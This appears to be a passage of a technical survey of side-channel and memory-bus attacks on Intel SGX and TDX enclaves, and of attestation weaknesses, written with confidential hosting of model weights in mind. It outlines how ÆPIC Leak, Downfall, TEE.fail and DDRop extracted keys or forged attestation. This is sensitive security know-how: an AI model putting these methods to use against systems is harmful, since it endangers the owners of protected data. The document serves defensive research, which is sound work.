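ÆPIC Leak can read only 37.5% of a page, because the APIC's valid data fills 4 of every 16 bytes and only every second cache line leaks. It gets around this limit by reading the registers that the processor saves at each interrupt, some of which land in readable positions. With SGX-Step, the attacker can interrupt the enclave after each instruction and read a secret as it passes through one of these registers. The usual routine for copying memory, for instance, moves data through a register whose upper half is readable, so the attacker can read half of everything the enclave copies that way.

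### What ÆPIC Leak extracted

Borrello and colleagues tested ÆPIC Leak on a Core i5-1035G1, an Ice Lake laptop chip with the latest microcode. They first attacked a test enclave filled with random data. With 2,000 repetitions for each cache line, they read 334.8 bytes per second with an error rate of 7.8%. Cutting the repetitions to 200 raised the speed to 1.76 kilobytes per second and the error rate to 16.0%.

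The attack also recovered a 128-bit AES key from an enclave that used Intel's cryptographic library. The library's AES code is constant-time, but the key still passes through registers. The attack read 96 bits of the key during one function and the other 32 during another. It took 1.35 seconds on average and succeeded for 94 of 100 keys. In the other six cases it picked up data from unrelated programs. After such a failure, an attacker could usually restart the enclave and try again.

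Recovering RSA keys took longer, at 81.81 seconds on average, and worked in 72 of 100 attempts. The researchers used 1,024-bit keys, half the length of those in the Plundervolt tests, and counted an attempt as successful if they fully recovered at least one of four secret numbers, since the rest can be calculated from any one of them. Single-stepping missed the right instruction in 18 of the failures, and in the other 10 the attack returned data from other processes.

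They also attacked Intel's official quoting enclave. They read its sealing key while it was decrypting the file that stores its EPID attestation key, then decrypted the file themselves. The file's authentication tag confirmed that they had the right sealing key. The paper gives no separate time for this attack. The stolen attestation key would allow forged attestations, as after Foreshadow and SGAxe. The researchers warn that TDX might also be affected, because it relies on SGX for attestation.

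The attack's speed on servers is less certain. The researchers tested an Ice Lake server chip, the Xeon Platinum 8375C, and found it vulnerable but published no extraction rates for it. These servers use DCAP instead of EPID, but a similar attack should be possible because DCAP's quoting enclave also keeps its attestation key in enclave memory. Hyperthreading would probably be on, because Intel did not recommend turning it off on chips with hardware fixes for the earlier leaks. The attack still works with hyperthreading off, but more slowly.

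### Closing the register range

The researchers reported the bug to Intel in December 2021. They suggested forcing the APIC into its newer mode, x2APIC, in which the operating system uses special instructions to access it and the old address range no longer works. They confirmed that this stops the leak completely, and it doesn't reduce performance. Flushing all the caches whenever an enclave exits would also have worked if hyperthreading was off, but each flush took about 322,000 processor cycles.

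Intel required x2APIC mode only on newer chips. In a Linux mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall (2022), the Intel engineer Daniel Sneddon wrote that Sapphire Rapids, the server generation after Ice Lake, and later chips would lock the APIC in x2APIC mode, while older chips would get microcode without the lock. Thomas Gleixner, a maintainer of the kernel's code for Intel processors, asked whether that microcode was "magic voodoo which pretends to be safe", and complained that the public documentation was empty. The reply was that the microcode clears the buffers, so reading the APIC leaks nothing. Sneddon (2022), in *x86/apic*, then changed Linux so that it would not try to leave x2APIC mode on a locked machine.

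ÆPIC Leak also proposes a defence for developers who can't wait for an update. The valid APIC bytes always hide the first 4 bytes of every 16, so an enclave could split up its secrets and store them only there. A 16-byte key would then take up 64 bytes, which is a small increase, but model weights would also need four times as much memory. Even then, an interrupt would expose any secret held in one of the readable registers at the time.

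### Downfall and the gather instruction

Downfall can attack ordinary programs without root access. It exploits vector instructions, which process several numbers at once in registers of up to 64 bytes. One of them, gather, loads up to 16 values from different places in memory into one register. In *Downfall*, Moghimi cites an Intel patent that describes how a processor may keep partial results when something interrupts a gather. That would require a temporary buffer, and other processor buffers had already leaked old data.

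This one did too. In the basic attack, the victim and the attacker run on the two threads of one core:

1. The victim loads a secret with a vector instruction, which leaves a copy in the buffer.
2. The attacker starts a slow memory read, to give the following instructions time to run before the processor cancels them.
3. The attacker runs a gather on an address that the processor can't serve quickly, such as memory that it is not allowed to cache. The processor transiently fills the register with old data from the buffer.
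4. The attacker recovers the data by timing the cache, as in Foreshadow.

Later experiments showed that the address in step 3 could be ordinary, so the attack does not need page faults or unusual kinds of memory. The attack also works when the two programs take turns on a single thread. Clearing the other buffers with VERW, Intel's remedy for the 2019 leaks, did not reduce the leak, and on some chips the leak increased. Moghimi's website, *Downfall* (2023), traces the flaw to memory optimisations that unintentionally expose the processor's internal vector registers.

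Many other instructions use the same buffer. Moghimi tested 1,604 instructions that read memory, and 850 of them leaked data. Those 850 included wide vector reads, fast memory copies, AES instructions and the instructions that restore a program's registers after an interruption. Cryptographic libraries often use such instructions because they are fast and run in constant time, so code written to resist side channels was particularly exposed. Neural network software also loads weights with wide vector reads, so Downfall could in principle leak the weights themselves.

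### How much Downfall leaks

Moghimi tested four chips, and all were vulnerable. To compare them, he ran two cooperating programs for 60 seconds at a time, one sending data through the buffer and the other reading it. The transfer rates depend heavily on how the sender loads its data and on what makes the gather fail. The table gives the best result for each chip.

| Processor | Generation | Highest rate, bytes per second |
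|---|---|---|
| Core i7-1165G7 | Tiger Lake | 5,870 |
| Xeon Gold 6230 | Cascade Lake | 2,570 |
| Core i7-8650U | Kaby Lake | 70 |
| Xeon Silver 4314 | Ice Lake server | 58 |

The figure for Ice Lake matters most because it is the only large server chip in the table that supports SGX. The figure is probably lower than what a determined attacker could achieve, since Moghimi had tuned the attack for Tiger Lake and did not investigate why Ice Lake leaked so much less, even though single readings looked similar on the two chips. On the other hand, the sender was cooperating, which an enclave would not do.

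In one attack on real secrets, the OpenSSL program encrypted data in one virtual machine while the attacker ran in another on the same core. The attacker collected 8-byte pieces for ten seconds, kept those that recurred often, and tried them in combination. This recovered all 100 of the 128-bit AES keys on the first attempt and 86% of the 256-bit keys. All the attacker needed to know about OpenSSL's code was that it uses the processor's AES instructions.

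The buffer can also contain data that the victim program did not request. On Tiger Lake, the fast-copy instruction could fetch up to 128 bytes past the end of the data being copied, even when the copy length was zero. Using an ordinary program and a kernel module specially written to include such a copy, Moghimi read 238 bytes of Linux kernel memory in 1.37 seconds.

Moghimi also reversed the leak to feed false values to the victim, as Load Value Injection had done with the earlier leaks. If the victim uses gather and then looks something up with the result, an attacker can plant false values in the buffer and steer that lookup to a secret. On the Tiger Lake chip, a test program leaked 8,734 bytes per second this way. Moghimi had made the attack easier by slowing down the victim's memory reads, and the victim was not an enclave.

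### The SGX demonstration

For SGX, Moghimi assumed the usual attacker, who controls the operating system. He used the Kaby Lake laptop chip from the table with the latest microcode, and did not rely on hyperthreading. The flushes Intel had added to enclave exits did not clear the vector buffer.

A secret has to pass through that buffer before the attacker can read it. Moghimi let the enclave load the secret into a vector register, then marked the enclave's code page as non-executable. Each time the enclave resumed, it faulted immediately and made no progress. The processor still restored and saved the registers each time, which put the secret back in the buffer, and the attacker ran a gather after every exit to read it.

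Moghimi used this method to steal a sealing key. The attack targeted the sealing function in Intel's development kit, just after it loads the key to prepare it for AES. It spent 10 seconds on each of the key's four 4-byte pieces, or 0.4 bytes per second at best. Sometimes an unrelated value appeared more often than the correct one and Moghimi had to run the attack again, but a few repetitions were enough. In this demonstration, Moghimi did not decrypt an attestation key or forge a quote.

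Moghimi did not repeat the SGX attack on the Ice Lake Xeon. That chip did leak data when programs took turns on a thread, as they do with an enclave when hyperthreading is off. The highest rate on the Xeon was about 3 bytes per second when the data leaked through restored registers, as in the SGX attack. A 16-byte key would not take long to leak at that rate. SC Media's *‘Downfall’ flaw leaves most Intel CPUs open to nearly undetectable attack* (2023) reports that Moghimi told the Black Hat security conference that servers using SGX were affected.

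Longer secrets are harder to extract because the attacker cannot choose which buffer entry leaks and has to put the fragments in order. Constantin-Sukul, Gammelgaard and colleagues used patterns across consecutive loads to piece together private keys of Kyber, a post-quantum encryption scheme with much longer keys than AES. The whole attack took less than 40 minutes and succeeded 60% to 70% of the time.

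### What the Downfall fix cost

Moghimi reported the flaw in August 2022, and Intel asked for secrecy until August 2023 while it prepared new microcode. The update stops gather from passing on data transiently, so later instructions must wait for the real values. Intel warned that some workloads could run up to 50% slower, depending on how much they rely on gather. Dense matrix multiplication reads its weights in order and should slow only a little, while software that looks up scattered entries in large tables could slow much more.

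For machines without the new microcode, Linux developers had the kernel turn off AVX, the family of vector instructions that includes gather. LWN's *Another round of speculative-execution vulnerabilities* (2023) quotes a description of this as "a *big* hammer" that breaks some badly written programs. This doesn't protect an enclave on a hostile host, because whoever controls the host can run any kernel. The enclave's users need the microcode, and Moghimi notes that they can verify that it is installed through attestation only after Intel has revoked the old keys and completed a TCB recovery.

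According to Intel, Downfall does not affect Alder Lake, Raptor Lake or Sapphire Rapids. Moghimi thinks this was a side effect of a major redesign, not a security decision. Which generations escaped each attack seems to have been largely luck, since ÆPIC Leak affected Alder Lake but not Tiger Lake, Downfall affected Tiger Lake but not Alder Lake, and Ice Lake was vulnerable to both. Better testing might have caught Downfall earlier. Transynther, an existing tool that generates random code to search for such leaks, found the flaw once Moghimi added the gather instruction, which it had never included.

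### MDPeek

In *MDPeek*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) found another shared part of the processor that Intel's fixes did not cover. Their attack reveals which way an enclave's code branches, but not the contents of its memory.

Sometimes a program writes to an address that the processor is still calculating, and then reads from memory. The processor can't yet tell whether the read depends on the write, so a component called the memory disambiguation unit predicts whether the read can safely go first. The unit keeps 256 small counters and picks one using the last 8 bits of the read instruction's address. The counter goes down by one if the read turns out to be independent of the write, and jumps to 15 if not.

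The attacker uses page faults to stop the enclave just before and just after a branch that depends on a secret. At the first stop, the attacker sets the relevant counters to 15, and at the second, uses timed reads to find which of them has dropped. Developers sometimes protect such branches by giving both sides the same number and types of instructions, but the two sides still read from different addresses and so usually change different counters.

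On a Core i7-6700K, Liu and colleagues recovered 2,048-bit RSA keys while the mbed TLS and wolfSSL libraries were generating them. Each attack needed a single run, which took about 830 milliseconds for mbed TLS and 880 for wolfSSL. When they combined several counters, the success rate was close to 100% across 1,000 keys for each library. Both libraries were vulnerable only at the compiler's highest optimisation level, which moved extra reads into the branches. The researchers also reconstructed fingerprint images from an image library, with 98.76% of the pixels correct, in about eight minutes per picture.

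MDPeek confirmed the leak on eight processors, but the only Xeon among them was the E-2314, a small-server chip. Large servers probably leak too, because one of the other chips tested was an Ice Lake laptop processor with the same core design as the Ice Lake Xeons. The researchers also report that the memory disambiguation unit has not changed in Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core chips. Intel confirmed the flaw and stressed that code should resist side channels, which leaves the repair to developers. Code without secret-dependent branches is safe. For other code, the researchers wrote a compiler change that creates a dependency between the write and the read, so the unit stays idle. It slowed test programs by 20% on average, compared with 140% or more for simpler defences. Like the earlier side channels, MDPeek threatens an enclave's keys much more than the model weights.

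### Flaws on later Xeons

Transient-execution flaws continued to affect SGX on large servers after Downfall. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the flaws that required a TCB recovery on each supported processor. One from early 2024, an incomplete branch prediction barrier, affected SGX on Sapphire Rapids. The barrier is supposed to stop earlier software from influencing the processor's predictions, the method SgxPectre used to misdirect enclaves. Another flaw from that round, Register File Data Sampling, required an SGX fix on the low-power Gemini Lake chip but did not affect the large Xeons.

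In May 2025 Intel disclosed Indirect Target Selection, another flaw in how processors predict the destinations of jumps. It required new microcode and a TCB recovery for SGX on Ice Lake Xeons. Intel lists Sapphire Rapids and the next two generations of large Xeons, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, as unaffected. These entries show that Intel considered SGX exposed, but they don't report leakage rates or any extraction of a key from an enclave.

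Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids did need an SGX fix in late 2024, for a flaw in the same power readings that PLATYPUS had exploited. The flaw also affected Ice Lake, but Granite Rapids was again unaffected. The TCB recovery of February 2026 applied only to TDX.

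## Devices on the memory bus, from WireTap to DDRop

Most of the earlier attacks took secrets from inside the processor, where enclave data is unencrypted, and Intel could fix many of the flaws with microcode. In 2025 and 2026, researchers instead attacked enclave data in main memory. They used interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and the motherboard and observe or alter memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Intel, microcode cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Existing servers will therefore remain vulnerable to interposer attacks for as long as they are in use.

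### What server SGX gave up

Besides the integrity code that let it withstand Rowhammer, the first version of SGX stored a counter for each memory location that rose with every write. The encryption used the counter, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. If someone put back an old ciphertext, it no longer matched the counter, and the processor rejected it. This ensured that the processor read the latest value, a guarantee called freshness.

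To stop an attacker from restoring an old counter along with the old data, a second layer of counters protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a few counters inside the chip itself. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra layer multiplies the memory covered by eight but makes the processor fetch more data whenever it uses enclave memory. Chuang and colleagues report that protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048, which would have required four more layers.

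Intel removed the counters instead. Server SGX uses a simpler engine, Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key (TME-MK), which adds only a small delay to each access but can't detect hardware that alters or replays data. According to Johnson and colleagues, it keeps data secret only if an attacker sees the ciphertext once and not while the system is changing the data, but an interposer can monitor the same memory location for as long as the machine runs.

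The old integrity checks had also protected against aliases, where two addresses lead to the same place in memory. An attacker could use an alias to reach enclave memory through an address that the processor doesn't guard. On servers, a spare bit in the error-correction data now records whether an enclave wrote a line of memory. Other software that reads a line written by an enclave gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that other software wrote, the processor disables SGX. For aliases within protected memory, SGX relies on the firmware's start-up check, which can't catch an alias that appears later.

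### Matching ciphertexts to known values

Without the counter, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and its address in memory. The same 16 bytes at the same address always give the same ciphertext until the key changes, which makes the encryption deterministic. Keysight (2025) compares the result to a predictable codebook. Suppose an enclave stores a number from 0 to 3, and that ciphertexts are only four characters long:

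| Value | Ciphertext at address A | Ciphertext at address B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9C41 | 3E7A |
| 1 | 27E8 | D105 |
| 2 | B03D | 68F2 |
| 3 | 5AF6 | 04BB |

The attacker first gets the enclave to store known values at address A and records their ciphertexts in a table. Later, the enclave stores a secret at the same address, and the interposer captures B03D, 9C41, B03D, 5AF6. The attacker looks these up in the table and recovers 2, 0, 2, 3 without learning the encryption key. The ciphertexts for address A don't help at address B, so the attacker needs a separate column for each address.

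An attacker who knows none of the stored values can still tell from a repeated ciphertext that the enclave has stored the same value again. The ciphertext side channels mentioned earlier exploit this, and they work even against constant-time code.

Real blocks are 16 bytes long and have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many to list, so the method works only where the program stores one of a few possible values. A random AES key is too unpredictable to look up, but code that makes ECDSA signatures handles its secret in small pieces. The program signs by multiplying a point on a curve by a secret number, k. To save time, it prepares a small table of multiples of that point, then uses k a few bits at a time to choose entries. A constant-time program may read the whole table to hide its choice, but it still has to store the chosen entry.

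Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched the stored entry against it, which revealed the corresponding bits of k. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each match gives four bits, so 64 matches give a 256-bit k. As in the CrossTalk attack, anyone who has a signature and its k can calculate the private key.

Model weights are a poor target for this method because a block holds eight two-byte weights, and an attacker would have to guess all eight correctly to recognise the ciphertext. The method is much more useful against the keys used for attestation.

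### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers had already attacked SGX through the memory bus in 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the addresses that an enclave accessed, which travel over the bus unencrypted (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The addresses revealed access patterns, much as page faults and cache timing do, but not the data. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and that some companies that relied on TEEs argued that such attacks needed expensive tools and a carefully controlled laboratory.

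WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cut the cost to about $1,000 in 2025. It reads traffic to DDR4 memory, the type used with third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, and matches ciphertexts as described above. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that the attack recovered the quoting enclave's signing key and that an attacker could install the device in person or in the supply chain.

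The same group extended the attack to DDR5, the newer type of memory, in TEE.fail. Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The equipment still cost less than $1,000, partly because the researchers bought old laboratory instruments second-hand.

A server needs at least eight memory modules before Intel's firmware will enable SGX or TDX, and TEE.fail could observe only part of one. The attack modifies the operating system to place the target data on that module. It also forces the data out of the caches, because accesses served from the cache never reach the bus, and controls the enclave's execution to match it to the recordings. TEE.fail therefore requires control of the operating system as well as a device inside the machine. A cloud host has both kinds of access, but a technician who can open the server and has no password for it could not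 carry out the attack alone.

Chuang and colleagues used it on Intel's provisioning certification enclave, which holds the key (the PCK) that certifies a server's attestation keys. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. The researchers extracted PCKs from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", its best status. They then created attestation keys and certified them with a stolen PCK, which let them sign SGX or TDX quotes for software running with no protection. They say this was the first complete theft of an attestation key from a fully trusted TDX machine.

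Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have been enough to stop these attacks. Secret Network, a blockchain system with private contracts, keeps the same master key in enclaves on every computer that validates its transactions. The researchers used the interposer to take a private key from one of these enclaves, then used that key to obtain the master key, without touching Intel's enclaves.

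The researchers also attacked AMD's newest servers. Software that controls an AMD host could once read the ciphertext of protected virtual machines, so AMD added Ciphertext Hiding to prevent this. The feature does not stop a device attached to the memory bus from reading the ciphertext, and they recovered signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL.

### Battering RAM

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks because their interposers only record traffic. An active interposer changes what the processor reads from memory or interferes with its writes. KU Leuven says its researchers built one, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros, and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

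Wilke's doctoral thesis describes how memory aliases made it possible to forge attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP, and notes that SGX and TDX prevent this with a check at start-up. Battering RAM gets past the check by behaving normally while the machine starts, then creating an alias in DDR4 memory. It then "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025).

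SGX is especially exposed to this because it encrypts all enclaves with the same key and relies on access checks to keep them apart. If an attacker uses the alias to get around those checks, the processor may decrypt one enclave's data for another. According to Keysight, the attacker can then read and write any enclave memory in unencrypted form. The data no longer has to be predictable, so an attacker could copy model weights directly instead of first stealing a key. On AMD machines, Battering RAM let attackers falsify attestation.

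### DDRop

DDR5 uses a different command format, which makes this kind of redirection impractical. In September 2026 researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an active attack that works on DDR5. It makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place, and the processor decrypts it and continues because it cannot check whether the data is current.

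The parts for each interposer cost $159 when built in batches of ten, excluding labour and development. TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit its old instruments, and the machine's owner might notice the slowdown. DDRop works with the bus at full speed. Someone can install the interposer in minutes, and the rest of the attack is software, but the attacker also has to control the operating system or hypervisor.

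DDRop works against SGX on servers, AMD SEV-SNP and TDX, though the most detailed results concern TDX. A TDX machine runs trusted firmware that manages the page tables of each protected virtual machine, so that the host can't change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it fills the page with empty entries. The attackers prepare that part of memory beforehand and then make those writes disappear, which leaves entries of their choice in the table. This worked every time, and it lets a virtual machine they control map its memory to any physical address in the server.

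What attackers can do next depends on which of two modes the server uses. Intel (2026) calls them logical integrity, which is the default, and cryptographic integrity, which adds an authentication code to the encrypted data. Each code covers one 64-byte cache line, and if it doesn't match, the processor returns a fixed pattern or raises an error (*TME-Box*, 2024).

| What DDRop achieved on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
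|---|---|---|
| Reading another virtual machine's private memory | Yes | Not shown |
| Putting another virtual machine into debug mode | Yes | Not shown |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

The attackers put a victim into debug mode by overwriting the data that records its settings. Their virtual machine writes with its own encryption key, so the processor gets random noise when it decrypts the result with the victim's key. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on the debug setting, which lets the hypervisor copy the victim's memory unencrypted. The attackers then restore the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. In cryptographic integrity mode, the noise would fail the authentication check.

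The forged measurement works in both modes because it involves only one encryption key. The attackers start a backdoored virtual machine and use the altered page tables to write a legitimate program's measurement over the record of what the machine loaded at the start. That record uses the machine's own key, so the false entry gets a valid authentication code. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, the firmware issues a valid one containing the false measurement. A model developer that checked this report would send its secrets to the backdoored machine.

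An attacker who steals a key through TEE.fail can forge quotes on any computer, even after removing the interposer. DDRop leaves the key inside the processor and gets it to sign a false statement, so the attacker needs the altered server for each forgery.

### The four attacks compared

| Attack | Memory | Access | Reported cost | Method | Main result on Intel servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Physical, or through the supply chain | About $1,000 | Passive | Signing key of the quoting enclave |
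| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Limited physical access | Under $50 | Active, redirects addresses | Reading and writing SGX enclave memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Passive | Keys to forge SGX and TDX quotes, from up-to-date machines |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | One brief visit, plus control of the operating system or hypervisor | $159 in parts | Active, drops writes | Forged TDX measurements, and access to other virtual machines in the default mode |

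The active devices were cheaper than the passive ones and did more damage. Making encryption less predictable would alone be enough to stop WireTap and TEE.fail, but not DDRop, because the processor would still accept old data as current. The original SGX design had counters that prevented both predictable encryption and the reuse of old data.

### Attacks that Intel and AMD exclude

AMD, like Intel, treats physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

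According to SecurityWeek, Intel said after Battering RAM that TME-MK, a feature of some Xeons, could provide additional protection, and it urged customers to secure their machines physically. TME-MK is of limited use against passive attacks because WireTap and TEE.fail exploit its repeated ciphertexts. Its optional authentication codes make tampering harder, but DDRop forged a measurement even with them switched on.

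Like Schneier and the VoltPillager researchers, De Meulemeester and colleagues object to the exclusion. They point out that technicians, administrators and contractors may already be able to reach the servers, that others might plant an interposer or a modified memory module while a server is in transit, and that a government might compel the provider to give it access. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, made a similar complaint in an Ars Technica article reproduced by Wombatech (2025): "These features keep getting broken, but that doesn't stop vendors from selling them". According to the article, chipmakers promote enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats.

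Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) defend the exclusion in *Proof of Cloud*, arguing that a large cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers' hardware. This is a good reason to expect honesty from the company as a whole, but a weaker reason to trust every technician, and it doesn't apply to a provider acting under a legal order. The argument also helps only if the customer knows which provider is running the machine, which ordinary attestation does not establish.

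### Why one exposed machine matters

A quote does not show where a machine is, so a key stolen from one machine can endanger a company whose servers are well guarded. Suppose a company runs its model on 500 servers in a guarded data centre and releases the decryption key to any machine with the right measurement and current patches. An attacker buys one compatible server, attaches an interposer at home and steals the server's PCK. If the attacker's request for the decryption key can reach the company, a forged quote from home will pass the same checks as a real one from the data centre.

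The danger is greatest for services that let anyone join. Chuang and colleagues showed this with BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX so that users don't have to trust its operators. With forged attestation, a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' transactions without being detected.

The researchers also attacked a setup closer to AI hosting. NVIDIA's graphics cards have their own form of attestation, which is meant to show that the card is protecting the data it processes. The researchers could take a genuine attestation from a card in another computer, which wasn't doing the work, and present it as their own. Combined with a forged TDX quote, this let them run the front end of a language model without TEE protection and still pass both checks.

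### Diverted connections

A customer who uses a single trusted host may still reach the wrong machine. Most services protect their connections with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic. In attested TLS, the server also sends a quote. The enclave fills in one field of the quote itself, usually with something specific to the connection, such as a hash of the server's TLS certificate. The client is supposed to conclude that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave that the quote describes.

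In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues described two attacks on this arrangement. In a diversion attack, two machines run identical software, so their measurements match, and someone on the network silently steers the client to the wrong one. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the genuine enclave and reuses its attestation in a separate connection with the client, then reads everything that passes between them. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a connection and that none prevented relay attacks. The flaw, which was rated high severity, affected systems including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

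Opinions differ on how much of attestation this undermines. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but says they concern one way of tying attestation to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna recommends attesting an enclave before sending it secrets, and it has a commercial interest in this answer because its own product works that way. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that if the quote includes the server's certificate, a relay attack also requires a private key stolen from the enclave or from the hardware's trusted parts. Sakurai concludes that, leaving aside software bugs and unknown flaws, stealing the key would require physical access. That requirement is less reassuring now that TEE.fail has carried out a physical attack on fully updated machines for less than $1,000.

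*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a client may receive a valid certificate and a valid attestation and still be unsafe if the two belong to different machines. The paper's proposed design, TL-SLatch, attests that the key material for the current connection came from inside the protected environment, and checks the service's identity separately.

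Tying attestation more closely to the connection prevents an attacker from mixing evidence from two machines. It doesn't help if the client reaches a single machine that runs the right software and has an interposer inside. The connection then ends in a genuine enclave with the expected measurement, and the attacker reads the secrets from memory after they arrive.

### Proving where a machine is

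After Chuang and colleagues reported TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began adding location checks or accepting only particular processors. Intel's certificates make this possible because they contain a unique platform identifier that stays the same when a security update changes the attestation keys. AMD and Arm have similar identifiers.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses these identifiers to let an organisation certify which servers it owns. The organisation reads each server's identifier from data signed by the chipmaker, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The customer performs ordinary attestation and checks that the identifier in the quote's certificates also appears in a certificate from the organisation. A PCK stolen from a server in someone's home fails this check, because Intel's certificate links the key to that server, which the organisation never certified. If a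 certified server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its own certificate for that server without waiting for Intel. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests with TDX and SGX.

Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, as part of its DCAP attestation software, but only for SGX and TDX. AMD can give a registered cloud provider its own type of signing key, which shows that a report came from that provider's machines. According to Sakurai, other organisations do not seem able to get such a key, based on AMD's documentation.

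Rezabek and colleagues use a second piece of hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software a machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres, and the customer compares the TPM's record with the measurements in the TDX quote. An attacker might run a virtual machine at home and forward TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. On servers whose tenants control the host software, the protected virtual machine guards against this by putting a hash of the expected TPM signing key into its attestation report. The signing key works only if the host started the approved software, so the attacker can't simply substitute another TPM or alter the host.

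On ordinary cloud virtual machines, the provider runs the TPM in software, so the proof depends more on the provider's honesty. Sakurai also objects that TPMs have had security flaws of their own, and cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds from a physical chip. The delay hardly matters when a server attests once before receiving model weights, but it would matter for a service that attests at every connection.

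The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register that links processors to physical locations. To add a machine, members may have to visit it in person or attach a tamper-evident tag, and a majority must then approve the entry. This avoids relying on a single organisation but takes far more work than signing a certificate.

All these schemes assume that nobody tampers with the machines inside the approved building. They can stop an attacker's own server from passing as one in a data centre, but they can't detect a technician who installs DDRop in a listed server.

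The location check also fails if someone steals a server's PCK while the server is in transit. The key's identifier will later appear on the organisation's approved list, so forged quotes will pass. Rezabek and colleagues assume that no one has compromised the machine before it reaches the provider. Sakurai makes the organisation responsible for its supply chain and suggests using Intel's SGX factory reset when installing a server, to discard any platform data that an attacker could later use to forge reports.

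## How Intel repairs SGX and how long users stay exposed

Intel does not issue fixes for attacks on the memory bus. For most other flaws in SGX, it carries out a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. This takes months, and in the meantime machines with a known flaw can still pass attestation. Researchers have used such machines to obtain the master key of a blockchain and the keys that protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs.

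### The steps of a TCB recovery

A typical recovery goes like this:

1. Researchers report a flaw to Intel and keep it secret while Intel works on a fix. This embargo lasted seven months for Foreshadow, eight for ÆPIC Leak and a year for Downfall.
2. Intel sends new microcode or firmware to computer makers, cloud companies and other partners, who test it and prepare their own updates.
3. Intel publishes a security advisory, and the partners release their updates. Intel (2023) schedules its advisories for the second Tuesday of the month.
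4. The new microcode has a higher security version number, which gives the machine new sealing and attestation keys. A running processor refuses to load microcode with a lower number than its current one.
5. The machine's owner installs the update and restarts the machine. If the fix changed the BIOS, the owner also has to register the server with Intel again and fetch a new certificate for its PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys.
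6. Intel publishes new verification data, a signed list of the versions it considers secure. Anyone who checks a quote against this list can see whether the machine has the fix.
7. The verifier decides whether to accept machines that lack it.

According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for server owners, the company aims for two recoveries a year.

Besides the machine patch, ÆPIC Leak required developers to rebuild their enclaves with a new version of Intel's development kit. Intel's verification data therefore gives even fully patched machines the status "SWHardeningNeeded", and Intel concedes that the data can't show whether a particular enclave has the software fix.

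### Waiting for a new BIOS

A processor loads its first microcode from the BIOS when the machine starts, and the operating system can load a newer version later. For some flaws, however, the fix shows up in attestation only if the BIOS loaded the new microcode. The maker of each computer or motherboard then has to build and test a new BIOS, and the owner has to install it.

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists how to install each fix. On Ice Lake Xeons, owners could install the 2025 fix for Indirect Target Selection from the operating system. They had to load the microcode, shut down every enclave, run an instruction that updates the version number and start the enclaves again. They could install the late 2024 fix for the power readings in the same way, but two other fixes in that recovery needed a new BIOS from the manufacturer, so owners could not complete the recovery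 on their own.

Cloud customers also have to wait for their provider to install the fix. After Downfall, Azure told Anjuna that it had begun installing Intel's microcode and would finish by 4 September 2023, nearly four weeks after the flaw became public. Customers could start maintenance on their own virtual machines sooner (Anjuna, 2024).

Updates sometimes cause problems. Intel's advisory on ÆPIC Leak mentioned a problem with installing the patch on Ice Lake servers and linked to a workaround. For an earlier round of fixes in 2022, Intel had planned to start identifying unpatched machines through its attestation service on 19 July. It postponed this, possibly until April 2023, because of feedback from partners and malfunctions in some products.

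### How long patches take

*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* studies how well these updates work in practice. It first classifies the known attacks on SGX, recording what each one can leak, which processors it affects, what a machine needs to regain trusted status, and whether Intel, the enclave's developer or both must fix it. For instance, Intel had to fix Foreshadow, but it leaves defenses against cache-timing attacks to developers. Load Value Injection required work from both.

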